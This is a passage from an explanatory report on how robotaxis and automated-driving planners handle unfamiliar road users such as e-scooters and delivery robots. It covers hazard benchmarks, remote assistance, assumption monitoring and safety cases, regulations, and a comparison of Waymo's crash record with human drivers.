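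If the object is already moving, the car can measure its speed instead of guessing it from the object's class. The class matters more when the object is hidden or standing still. If an object standing 10 metres from the crossing point can accelerate at 2 m/s², it needs 3.2 seconds to get there, so the car can drive at up to 57 km/h. If it can accelerate at 9 m/s² to a top speed of 7 m/s, it needs only 1.8 seconds, and the car's limit falls to 28 km/h.

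### The price of caution

A car programmed to assume the worst about every unfamiliar object would crawl through any street that has many of them. At 20 km/h instead of 40, a kilometre takes three minutes instead of one and a half, and other traffic has to wait behind the car. Shah and colleagues saw signs of this trade-off in their planner. When they cut the predicted uncertainty to a quarter, the car's progress rose from 60 to 70 per cent of an expert driver's, and the average time to a possible collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain both changes.

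Hard braking can also cause a rear-end crash. Suppose a human driver follows the car at 40 km/h with a gap of 11 metres, or one second, and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both vehicles brake at 6 m/s², the follower hits the car, because stopping in time would require a gap of almost 17 metres. If the car brakes at only 3 m/s² and the follower still brakes at 6 m/s², a gap of 7 metres is enough. But the car then needs 26 metres to stop instead of 16, so it has to start braking earlier.

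Slowing down early avoids much of this conflict. A car that slows from 40 to 20 km/h at 2 m/s² needs about 23 metres, and the driver behind has plenty of time to react. This works when the car detects the unfamiliar object from far enough away, but not when a rider appears from behind a van.

A stationary car can also be dangerous, because it may block a tram line or stand in a motorway lane where other drivers don't expect it. Operators' fallback plans therefore often involve more than braking. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, says that a lorry that gets no reply to a request for help might, for example, pull safely off the freeway.

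### Testing planners on edited scenes

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) tests how planners respond to exceptional hazards. It provides 3,181 pairs of scenes, each with real camera images from the nuScenes dataset and a copy edited to add a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden spot or a collapsed road surface. Everything else in a pair is the same, including the car's recent movement and its navigation command, so any change in the planned path comes from the edit. People checked 168 of the pairs and accepted 163.

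Once a scene is edited to put a hole in the human driver's recorded path, that path is no longer a valid answer. Luo and colleagues therefore marked a danger zone in each edited scene and checked whether the planned path entered it. A second score also penalised paths that passed too close to the zone.

| Planner | Paths entering the danger zone | Clearance score (100% is best) |
|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78% | 21% |
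| Impromptu VLA | 79% | 20% |
| LightEMMA | 80% | 19% |
| VAD | 80% | 14% |
| AutoVLA | 82% | 10% |
| OmniDrive | 83% | 10% |
| DrivoR | 92% | 5% |

All seven planners did badly. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most in response to the hazard, by 2.2 metres on average, but planners that reacted sometimes moved the wrong way or not far enough.

These are research planners, so the results are weak evidence about any particular robotaxi. The test also scores a single planned path, whereas a real car replans many times a second and might still brake. Without a comparison with a human driver or with full braking, it is hard to tell how many of the hazards were avoidable at the recorded speed. Most of the hazards are familiar things in dangerous places. This makes the poor scores more worrying for new kinds of road users, because a planner that drives into a pedestrian has problems that better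 classification won't fix.

### Driving models that reason in words

Impromptu VLA, LightEMMA, AutoVLA and OmniDrive build on vision-language models, which could in principle infer that a person standing on a small motorised board may move fast, even if the driving data contain no such board. But in ExceptionDrive the four did not clearly outperform the others, and the best scores came from ST-P3, a 2022 planner that doesn't use language.

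Luo and colleagues also tried giving a language model a written reminder, generated by an auxiliary model, of whether the scene contained a hazard, what kind, and what to do about it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model, then chose one of five strategies, such as slowing down or stopping. With the reminder, its share of acceptable choices rose from 52 to 71 per cent, and insufficiently cautious choices fell from 46 to 29 per cent. However, the auxiliary model was given the benchmark's list of hazard types, so the result shows that a list helps with the hazards on it, but not whether it would help with others. Larger models may also do better.

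*SanDRA* (2025) combines a language model with set-based prediction, because the language model's decisions can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. The language model proposes an action, and the software checks it against the regions that other road users could occupy. This guarantees that the car avoids collisions as long as the others stay within the assumed traffic rules and motion models. For a new kind of road user, the guarantee again depends on the limits that engineers have assumed.

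### Asking a person for help

When the software cannot resolve a situation, it can request remote assistance, in which staff in an operations centre advise or direct the car. Koopman considers this essential for today's robotaxis and sets four conditions for its safety. The car must detect when it needs help. The assistant must understand the scene, and must have enough time and control to resolve the situation. The assistant's mistakes must also be rare, because the car may be unable to catch them.

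In early 2026 seven companies described their practice in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Waymo wrote that its cars ask for help in ambiguous situations even when they could proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. This suggests that Waymo has set a low threshold for asking. But Koopman is concerned that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. If a car classifies a scooter rider as a pedestrian with 98 per cent confidence, even a very low threshold will not make it ask for help.

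The assistant may have to review what happened before the request to understand the scene, for example to find out whether a person lying on the ground tripped or was hit. Koopman estimates that this could take tens of seconds or longer. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what the car intends to do, while Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request. Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", but doesn't give a figure.

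The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published the delays in transmission:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |

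The time a person needs to think matters more than these delays. In the example above, the scooter arrives after 1.4 seconds, too soon for anyone to read a request and answer it. Waymo says that requests are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time. Remote assistance can therefore help a car move on after it has stopped in front of a strange object, but the car has to manage the approach alone.

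The staff's control is also limited. Six of the seven companies say their staff only give advice and do not drive the car. Tesla's staff can take over as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h) and driving at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training. If advice doesn't solve the problem, someone may have to go to the car.

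No company told the senator how often its cars ask for help. Waymo says only that requests per mile have fallen materially. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now, but it does not give the total number of interactions.

Waymo's staffing figures give a rough upper limit on how often assistants can answer its cars. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, which together drive more than 4 million miles a week, so at most 10.6 seconds of an assistant's time is available per mile. If an answer takes 20 seconds, the assistants could give at most about one every two miles. The true rate is probably far lower, since they are unlikely to be busy all the time.

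Many cars asking for help at once can overwhelm a small staff. If 800 cars sent requests at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need about six minutes to reach the last car. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests about dark traffic lights than staff could answer promptly. Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though some had other causes, such as congestion. The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests. A new kind of vehicle could cause a similar surge if hundreds of them appeared at once.

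All seven companies told the senator that their cars would reject unsafe advice from remote assistants. His office doubts this because federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear of solid obstacles. But if it requested help because it couldn't tell what an object was or how it would move, it has little basis for checking what the assistant says about either.

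## What must happen after release when a new road user appears?

If a new kind of road user appears after release, somebody has to notice it, work out whether the safety case still holds, and change the vehicle or its area of operation if it doesn't. Poddey and colleagues call doing this continuously **ongoing validation**. Most of the preparation comes before release, because engineers can only check assumptions they have written down.

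Poddey and colleagues want engineers to collect evidence for each assumption, attach an assumption monitor that signals when the assumption no longer holds, and prepare a response. The response may be a recovery, which returns the vehicle to normal operation, or a degradation, such as a safe stop, which limits what the vehicle does so that nobody gets hurt. If these measures are not enough in the long run, the engineers have to redesign.

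### Writing down an assumption

Suppose a safety case assumes that nothing on the sidewalk moves faster than 15 km/h. The engineers use this figure to set the car's speed when it turns across a sidewalk where a hedge hides people until they are 6 metres from the crossing point. A person moving at 15 km/h covers that distance in 1.44 seconds. A car that reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that time from about 20 km/h, so the engineers set 20 km/h as the turning speed. An e-scooter at 25 km/h covers the same distance in 0.86 seconds, which would lower the safe turning speed to 8 km/h.

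The assumption that nobody on the sidewalk goes faster than 15 km/h fails on the first day if taken literally, because fast runners and some cyclists do. The engineers need to assume a rate instead, for example that at most 1 in 10,000 people on the sidewalk exceeds that speed, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable at that rate.

Such a rate can serve as a **safety performance indicator**, a measurement with a threshold, used to test whether a claim in the safety case still holds. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers can use these indicators to keep a safety case up to date. One of its examples is the share of emergency manoeuvres that end with the vehicle in a state of reduced risk.

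Poddey and colleagues say a monitor must not share the limitations of the model it checks. A monitor for new road users should therefore use measured speed and a map of the sidewalks, not the model's class labels.

The alarm threshold has to allow for chance variation. If a fleet tracks 140,000 people on sidewalks each week, it should see about 14 moving faster than 15 km/h. An alarm set at 26 a week would go off by chance about once in seven years. If hire scooters then appear and make up 1 in 2,000 sidewalk users, they add 70 fast-moving users a week, and the count reaches 26 on the third day. At 1 in 20,000, they add only seven a week. The alarm then has about a 16 per cent chance of going off each week, so it takes six weeks on average to do so.

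### From the alarm to a revised safety case

The table follows the faster of these two arrivals. The times are invented, but the order follows the process that Loba and colleagues describe.

| Time | Work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | Respond to the alarm | Cars turn at 8 km/h where something blocks the view, or take another route |
| Week 1 | Look for the cause | Video shows hire scooters, a few cyclists and some tracking errors |
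| Week 2 | Trace the assumption | Engineers list every claim and test that relies on 15 km/h |
| Months 1 to 6 | Redesign | A new class of road user, wider speed ranges in tests, retrained software |
| Next release | Revise the safety case | A new speed assumption with its own evidence and monitor |

Loba and colleagues distinguish recalibrating an assumption or its threshold from changing the structure of the argument. They expect many alarms in early commercial service to need only recalibration. Their main example is a lorry that must not drive in heavy snow. If it misses snowfall too often, the engineers might adjust the threshold, change the sensors or narrow the ODD. They may also have to correct the template for the company's later safety cases. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't test how well the process works in a real company.

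Recalibration is the cheapest option. Raising the limit from 15 to 25 km/h would stop the alarm at once, but it would not make a car that still turns at 20 km/h any safer. The new limit is sound only if every claim that relied on the old one still holds. It must also be checked itself, since some scooters can reach 45 km/h.

According to Loba and colleagues, a safety case should never be invalid after deployment, but no monitor can guarantee this. In the example, the assumption had been false for two days before the alarm, and with the slower arrival it would have been false for weeks.

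A design margin can cover part of that delay. Poddey and colleagues advise against designing a system to work close to the boundary of what is acceptable. A car that turns at 15 km/h instead of 20 can stop in time for a sidewalk user moving at up to 18 km/h, so a small error in the assumed speed would do no harm. The margin would not be enough for a scooter at 25 km/h.

Poddey and colleagues also propose that engineers set constraints the vehicle must always obey, and monitor these as well as the listed assumptions. If an assumption fails, a constraint may still prevent an accident. But the constraint against entering a space that another road user could reach at the same moment depends on an assumed top speed. If the engineers use the same 15 km/h there, one faster scooter can make both the assumption and the constraint fail.

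### When no monitor fires

A monitor can detect only what engineers decided to measure. Poddey and colleagues sort the possible relations between the developers' model and reality into regions. The table shows the six regions that a vehicle can reach.

| | Vehicle is acceptably safe | Vehicle is not acceptably safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reality matches the model** | The goal of development | Ordinary testing can find the problem |
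| **Reality differs, and a monitor covers the difference** | An alarm, with no harm done | An alarm, ideally before serious harm |
| **Reality differs, and no monitor covers it** | Tests seem to confirm a false belief | Only an unacceptable loss reveals the problem |

The bottom right-hand cell is the residual region. One example would be a low, motorised cargo trolley with a matt black cover that reflects hardly any laser light. It travels at 6 km/h, so it breaks no speed assumption. The car's tracker may not list it, in which case it can't appear in any count of unusual tracks, and the company learns about such trolleys when a car hits one.

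Engineers can shrink this region with monitors that catch many kinds of error, for example by comparing every forecast with what happened next. If the software predicts that a scooter rider will move at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second and the rider travels at 6.9, the forecast is wrong by 5.5 metres after one second. The same comparison would catch a robot that stops unexpectedly, even if nobody had anticipated robots. It would still miss the trolley, because the software makes no forecast for an object it has not detected. To catch such misses, the company needs signals that don't depend on perception, such as a bump recorded by an acceleration sensor or a complaint from a pedestrian.

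### How long a fleet takes to notice

The cars' recordings may contain a new kind of road user that no alarm detected. A company can search the recordings with the same unfamiliarity scores that a car might use on the road. False alarms are less harmful here because they take up a reviewer's time instead of causing needless braking, but there are a great many of them.

A fleet of 3,000 cars, about the size of Waymo's, that covers 4 million miles (6.4 million km) a week at an average of 15 mph (24 km/h) drives for about 267,000 hours. With 18 false alarms an hour, as in the earlier example, the software would produce 4.8 million clips a week. Ten reviewers who each watch 1,000 clips per working day would get through 1 per cent of them. If the software flags half of all encounters with the new road user, the reviewers would see about 1 encounter in 200.

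Suppose the fleet encounters the new road user once per million kilometres. It has to drive about 3 million km for a 95 per cent chance of at least one encounter. If the company notices only 1 encounter in 200, the fleet has to drive about 600 million km for a 95 per cent chance that the company notices at least one. The table shows how long each fleet takes to reach that chance of noticing, assuming that cars in both fleets drive the same distance each week.

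| Share of encounters noticed | 3,000 cars | 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 days | 14 weeks |
| 1 in 20 | 9 weeks | 5 years |
| 1 in 200 | 1.8 years | 54 years |

Even the large fleet's operator may therefore take nearly two years to notice something its cars meet six times a week. Sorting the clips better would help more than adding cars, for instance by grouping similar clips so that a reviewer can dismiss a thousand clips of puddles at once. A small fleet also produces fewer clips, so its reviewers can watch a larger share of them.

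If a newcomer becomes more common, the company is likely to notice it sooner. If encounters double every ten months, as trips on hire scooters once did, the wait falls from 54 years to less than five. But the company still needs about 600 encounters for the same 95 per cent chance.

Safety depends on whether the company notices the new road user before a car fails dangerously near one. Let d be the chance that the company notices a given encounter, and f the chance that the encounter goes dangerously wrong. Ignoring encounters where both happen, the probability that the failure comes first is f/(f + d). If f is 1 in 1,000 and d is 1 in 200, that is 17 per cent. Raising d to 1 in 20 cuts it to 2 per cent. Fleet size and growth don't affect this probability, because they speed up both kinds of event equally. In the residual region, d is zero and the probability is 1.

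Companies could also share what they find. Ten fleets of 100 cars that pooled their sightings would notice a new kind of road user ten times sooner than one fleet alone, if they all drove in similar traffic. A United Nations task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information is to hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026, according to an agenda summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The task force could become a channel for such warnings, although its programme for 2027 is still open.

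### Estimating risk while driving

A car can also continuously estimate how reliable its own software is in the current conditions. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) present a proof of concept for a self-parking car's object detector. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its causes back to measurable conditions in the ODD, such as rain, fog, lighting and the car's speed.

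They then turn this tree of causes into a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes feeding into it. Other nodes represent how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios and how much the detector's outputs vary when parts of its neural network are randomly switched off. When the car measures heavy rain, for example, it enters that measurement into the network and recalculates the probability that the detector is working adequately. A planner could slow the car when that probability falls below a limit.

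This approach suits changes in weather or light, which the network already contains, but it helps little with new road users. The published example includes only drivers and pedestrians as traffic participants, so a street full of scooters would not lower the estimate unless it also made the detector's output more erratic. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and the work demonstrates software but does not show that its estimates match real failure rates.

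### Testing a retrained vehicle

The cars do not learn on their own as they drive, but the company can retrain their software once it has recordings of the new road user. According to a UN document on artificial intelligence, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining a regulated safety system creates a new version. The manufacturer has to verify, validate and assess the system again, and distribute the new version as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156 on vehicle software updates.

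Regression testing checks whether a new version can still do everything the old one could. It should compare the versions case by case, because a lower total can hide new failures. Suppose the old version fails in 100 of 100,000 recorded encounters and the new one fails in 90. The new version may have fixed 50 failures and introduced 40. If 30 of those 40 involve wheelchair users, who account for only 500 of the encounters, and none of the fixes do, the failure rate for wheelchair users has risen by six percentage points.

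Small groups of road users are also hard to test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with a certain type of road user, engineers need about 30,000 such encounters without a failure. For a machine that arrived last month, they will have to simulate most of these. A fix may also not work on the street. Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses in Austin in late 2025 after a software update.

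### Standards and laws at the end of 2026

Published standards cover much of this work, though they are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Clause 13 of ISO 21448, on the period after release, covers what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve safety issues found there. The standard's introduction gives "field monitoring of SOTIF incidents" as an example (ISO, 2022). A manufacturer that monitored only incidents would learn of many new road users only after something had gone wrong, whereas a count of fast sidewalk users would give an earlier signal.

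The more recent ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), deals specifically with Level 3 and 4 vehicles. It includes sections on field monitoring with data collection, managing changes during operation, and crashes and incidents. It exempts any system that was in operation or under development before its publication in April 2025, including those in robotaxi services already carrying passengers. By December 2025, ISO had marked the document for revision.

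UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, goes further. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that it requires safety performance indicators and feedback from the field, because a company may still be quite uncertain about safety at release. Koopman was a principal author of UL 4600 and unsurprisingly prefers it, but the approaches do differ.

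The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It was not yet in force in early December, because the UN notice gives countries six months to object, until the end of January 2027. Manufacturers will then need a safety management system that covers the whole life of the automated driving system and passes an audit, according to UN News. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a companion Global Technical Regulation, which sets up a similar framework for monitoring and reporting after deployment. Countries have to incorporate that regulation into their own law.

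The duties after release may still change. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists in-service monitoring and safety case requirements among the UN working group's future work. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, six countries and the European Union asked in November 2026 for a mandate to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA also regards the rules as the start of an evolving framework.

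Since 2022, the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has made a safety argumentation a condition of type approval, as Loba and colleagues note. It also requires manufacturers to report on vehicles in service. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published guidance on interpreting the regulation.

China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024 and makes compliance a condition of market access. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, it covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automatic parking. TechNode reports that its subjects include safety assurance and remote assistance. If a Level 4 vehicle has to abandon a trip, it must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in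 its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. This rule governs the vehicle's immediate response, but mistaking a scooter rider for a pedestrian would not by itself trigger such a stop.

Chinese cities also impose duties on operators. Shanghai's rules of October 2026 require an operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless test or demonstration vehicle within 15 minutes, and to suspend activity and report after certain serious crashes.

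**United States.** Federal law relies more on action after harm has occurred. According to Koopman and Widen, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for a defect that it can link to a pattern of losses, and can then investigate and require a recall. Since 2021 the agency has also used a standing order to collect crash reports from companies that run automated vehicles. A 2025 revision gave them five days to report the most serious crashes, including those in which a car hits a vulnerable road user.

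The order's definition of a vulnerable road user covers anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. Without amendment, it would cover a person on a machine invented next year, but not a delivery robot, which carries nobody. Because reporting begins only after a crash, the reports cannot reveal a failed assumption that has not yet caused one.

### When does a new road user become foreseeable?

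Safety rules often limit a manufacturer's duty to what is "reasonably foreseeable". It is unfair to expect engineers to prepare for every imaginable machine, but a generous reading of the phrase would excuse a company that did not look for new road users.

ISO 21448 applies the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" mainly to misuse, meaning use in a way the manufacturer did not intend. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by the vehicle's user or by other road participants. It lists effects of the surroundings, including other users, as a separate source of hazards, and does not limit them to what is reasonably foreseeable. A person who rides a scooter along the sidewalk is not misusing the automated car, so a manufacturer cannot dismiss the rider as unforeseeable misuse. The specification was incomplete, and ISO notes that such a gap can be known or unknown at any point in the system's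 life.

An activist who immobilises a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet is harder to classify. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which may include this one. ISO/TS 5083 defines a road user as a "traffic participant on, or adjacent to, an active roadway". ISO took this definition from an older SAE document but dropped the condition that the person must be there to travel. The activist may therefore count as a road user, even if the act falls outside ISO 21448.

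The phrase contains no date. A sensible reading would have the duty grow as evidence accumulates, as in the table below. This reading is a proposal, not settled law.

| Evidence | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is on sale | Private e-scooters before 2017 | Check it against the written assumptions |
| It is in traffic somewhere | Hire scooters in Santa Monica, September 2017 | Record it there and begin tests |
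| A law or permit will admit it locally | Germany before 15 June 2019 | Have a restriction or an update ready for that day |
| The developer's own cars have recorded it | Fast tracks on a sidewalk | Restrict operation until the safety case holds again |

By this reading, a developer in Austin could have foreseen hire scooters some months before they arrived in 2018. Delivery robots have been foreseeable in American cities since at least Virginia's 2017 law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN expert groups concluded in June 2026 that delivery robots and urban shuttles might need their own vehicle categories. A manufacturer now seeking approval under UN rules could hardly claim that either was unforeseeable.

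Local notice is often too short for a redesign. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists several districts and cities that adopted rules for driverless delivery vehicles in 2026. The rules took effect 37 days after publication in Yantai, 14 days after issue in Shenzhen's Longgang district, and 10 days after publication in the city's Pingshan district. A developer that needs six months to collect data, retrain and retest can only restrict its cars in that time. It has to begin the technical work when the vehicles appear elsewhere, which in China was years before these rules.

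The manufacturer need not be the only party with a duty to act. The operator can keep its cars off certain streets within hours, while the manufacturer may need months to change the software. A city that licenses a scooter company knows the launch date before any robotaxi encounters one of the scooters, so it could warn robotaxi operators with little effort.

Monitoring also makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody could have foreseen a new machine. Once its logs contain a hundred clips of the machine, that claim is weak, even if no employee watched them. If monitoring were optional, companies would therefore have a reason to record less. A legal duty to monitor removes that incentive, because a company that failed to monitor would be breaking a rule.

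### Hazards that nobody has identified

Koopman and Widen doubt that existing standards address the right problem. In the usual automotive practice, engineers identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risk of each, and then regard the vehicle as safe. A defect found after release counts as a mistake in development or manufacturing. Koopman and Widen object that this leaves too little room for hazards nobody had identified. ISO 21448 does allow for repeated improvement, but in their reading it still presumes that risk is acceptable at first release. Reaching acceptable risk by then may be impossible if many rare hazards together account for much of the risk.

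One proposal is to define safety as meeting a set of constraints throughout the system's life, and to make feedback from the field part of safety engineering. It would also drop the words "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, so that a manufacturer remains responsible when the environment changes. The vehicle would have to recognise when it has left the conditions it was designed for and respond acceptably.

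That last demand is the hardest to meet. A car can measure rain and stop when it is too heavy, but to enforce a limit such as "only streets without fast sidewalk traffic", it has to detect the traffic that its designers left out. Koopman and Widen consider recognising such a limit harder than stopping safely. They base their argument on robotaxi incidents and the wording of standards, which show that the definitions have gaps but not how many accidents better definitions would prevent.

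A defender of the current rules can reply that they include more than hazard lists. The UN regulation requires the manufacturer to manage safety over the whole life of the system and monitor its performance, even for hazards nobody named in advance. This answers much of the complaint that Koopman and Widen made two years before the regulation. Like the defender, they think it unreasonable to expect designers to assess every risk before deployment.

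But an audit of a management system mainly establishes that a company has a process. The company may follow that process perfectly while its software classifies every scooter rider as a pedestrian and its monthly report shows nothing unusual. An auditor could test for this by asking for the list of assumptions and the monitor attached to each, then inserting recorded scooter tracks from another city into the fleet's data. If no alarm follows within the time the safety case allows, the company has no working way to detect new road users, even though it has a process for responding to them.

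## What does the record of robotaxis on public roads show?

A vehicle that copes badly with surprises will probably hurt people if it drives far enough. Waymo has published the most detailed record for checking whether this happens. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They drove at least a third of that distance in the first half of 2026, judging by the earlier total in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

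### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human rates come from police records and official mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways. Robotaxis spend much of their time in busy districts, where crashes are more common, so Waymo weights the human rates by where its cars drive. It also raises the human injury count, because drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to police. It counts its own cars' crashes regardless of fault.

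| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99) |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% (79–85) |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97) |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94) |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92) |
| Injury crash with an e-scooter rider | No figure | No figure | No figure |

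The totals in the first two rows follow from Waymo's published rates. The intervals are calculated from the counts, so they allow for random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the distance driven so far too short for a statistically significant result.

An earlier version of the comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), has passed peer review. It sorted crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims for bodily injury were also lower. Over 25.3 million miles, they were 92 per cent below those of the general driving population and 90 per cent below those of drivers with recent car models.

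The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. The researchers read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes that met this test was 68 per cent below the human rate (interval 60 to 75 per cent).

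Teoh and colleagues had very few crashes involving road users outside cars. Waymo's rate was 0.24 times the human rate for pedestrians (interval 0.03 to 1.69, from one crash) and 1.19 times for cyclists (0.38 to 3.69, from three). Neither result establishes that Waymo's rate differs from the human rate. They had to leave e-scooters out of the comparison because police records don't identify them. Among 736 crashes of all companies, including those with a test driver aboard, they found ten with e-scooters or similar small vehicles. Four of the ten were possibly serious enough to report.

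### How much depends on the benchmark

The two studies disagree widely about how often humans crash. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's cars to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 0.67 |

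In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes is large enough to explain the gap between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues, probably because they averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach seems fairer for a taxi service, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model of where crashes happen. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's cars have roughly half as many injury crashes as human drivers, or fewer.

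The choice of human crash rate matters most for cyclists. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have about 14 cyclist crashes in 271.3 million miles, instead of the 65 Waymo estimates. Waymo's actual count of nine would not be significantly lower than 14. For pedestrians, the expected number would drop from 93 to about 23, still well above the seven crashes that occurred. The evidence that robotaxis are safer than human drivers is therefore stronger for pedestrians than for cyclists. Nobody has a human crash rate for e-scooter riders to compare with.

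The comparison also favours robotaxis because some of them are empty when they crash, with nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more serious driverless crashes of all American operators up to 2024. Somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of them, compared with 66 per cent of similar crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty cars don't affect the figures for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car. Waymo adds that crashes in which an airbag deployed, which are counted whether or not anyone was hurt, also fell by 82 per cent.

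### Why a low rate is evidence about surprises

A scenario catalogue contains only situations that somebody listed, but a crash total also includes crashes caused by unlisted ones. Even if unlisted situations caused all 182 of Waymo's injury crashes, they would account for 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 from all causes. By that benchmark, unlisted situations have caused fewer injury crashes so far than replacing the human driver has prevented.

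Waymo similarly argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week and regularly meet hard situations, so their crash rate would not be so low if they couldn't handle many of them. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) describes two clips Waymo released. In one, a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked car and the robotaxi stops in time. In the other, a cyclist crosses against a red light at night and the robotaxi avoids a collision.

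Any decent catalogue would include both, so the clips are weaker evidence than the total. Over 271 million miles, the cars must also have met things that no engineer had written down, and in nearly all cases nobody got hurt. This is probably because general abilities, such as tracking any solid object and braking for it, work even when the car mislabels the object or has no label for it. The record is good evidence that a gap in a catalogue does not always lead to a crash.

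### Collisions with newcomers

On 27 December 2024, a Waymo car in Los Angeles hit a Serve Robotics sidewalk delivery robot, according to the AI Incident Database's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024). The federal report, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, states that the car was turning right on a green light while the robot crossed against a steady red hand signal. Gadget Review's *Waymo Robotaxi Collides with Delivery Robot in Los Angeles Intersection* reports that Waymo's software had identified the robot as an "inanimate object". The car braked but still hit the robot at 4 mph (6 km/h). Nobody was hurt.

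Most inanimate objects, such as bins, don't cross the road, so a forecast based on this label would probably have shown the robot staying where it was. It is unclear whether the label delayed the braking or whether Waymo changed anything afterwards.

Collisions with scooters are more common, but few of the reports suggest that a robotaxi crashed because scooters were unfamiliar to it. The clearest test of a robotaxi's reactions came in Phoenix in May 2025, when a scooter rider ran a red light and turned into the path of a Waymo car, according to a report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut. The car braked, the scooter touched its front bumper, and the rider left with no apparent injury.

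In five other reports, the car was stopped or slowing. Two describe passengers who opened a door into the path of a passing rider. In a third, from San Francisco in June 2026, a motorised scooter ran into the back of a car slowing for a red light. In a fourth, a rider hit a stationary car with a test driver aboard and alleged moderate injuries. The third and fourth crashes may have involved mopeds, because the reports use "scooterist" loosely.

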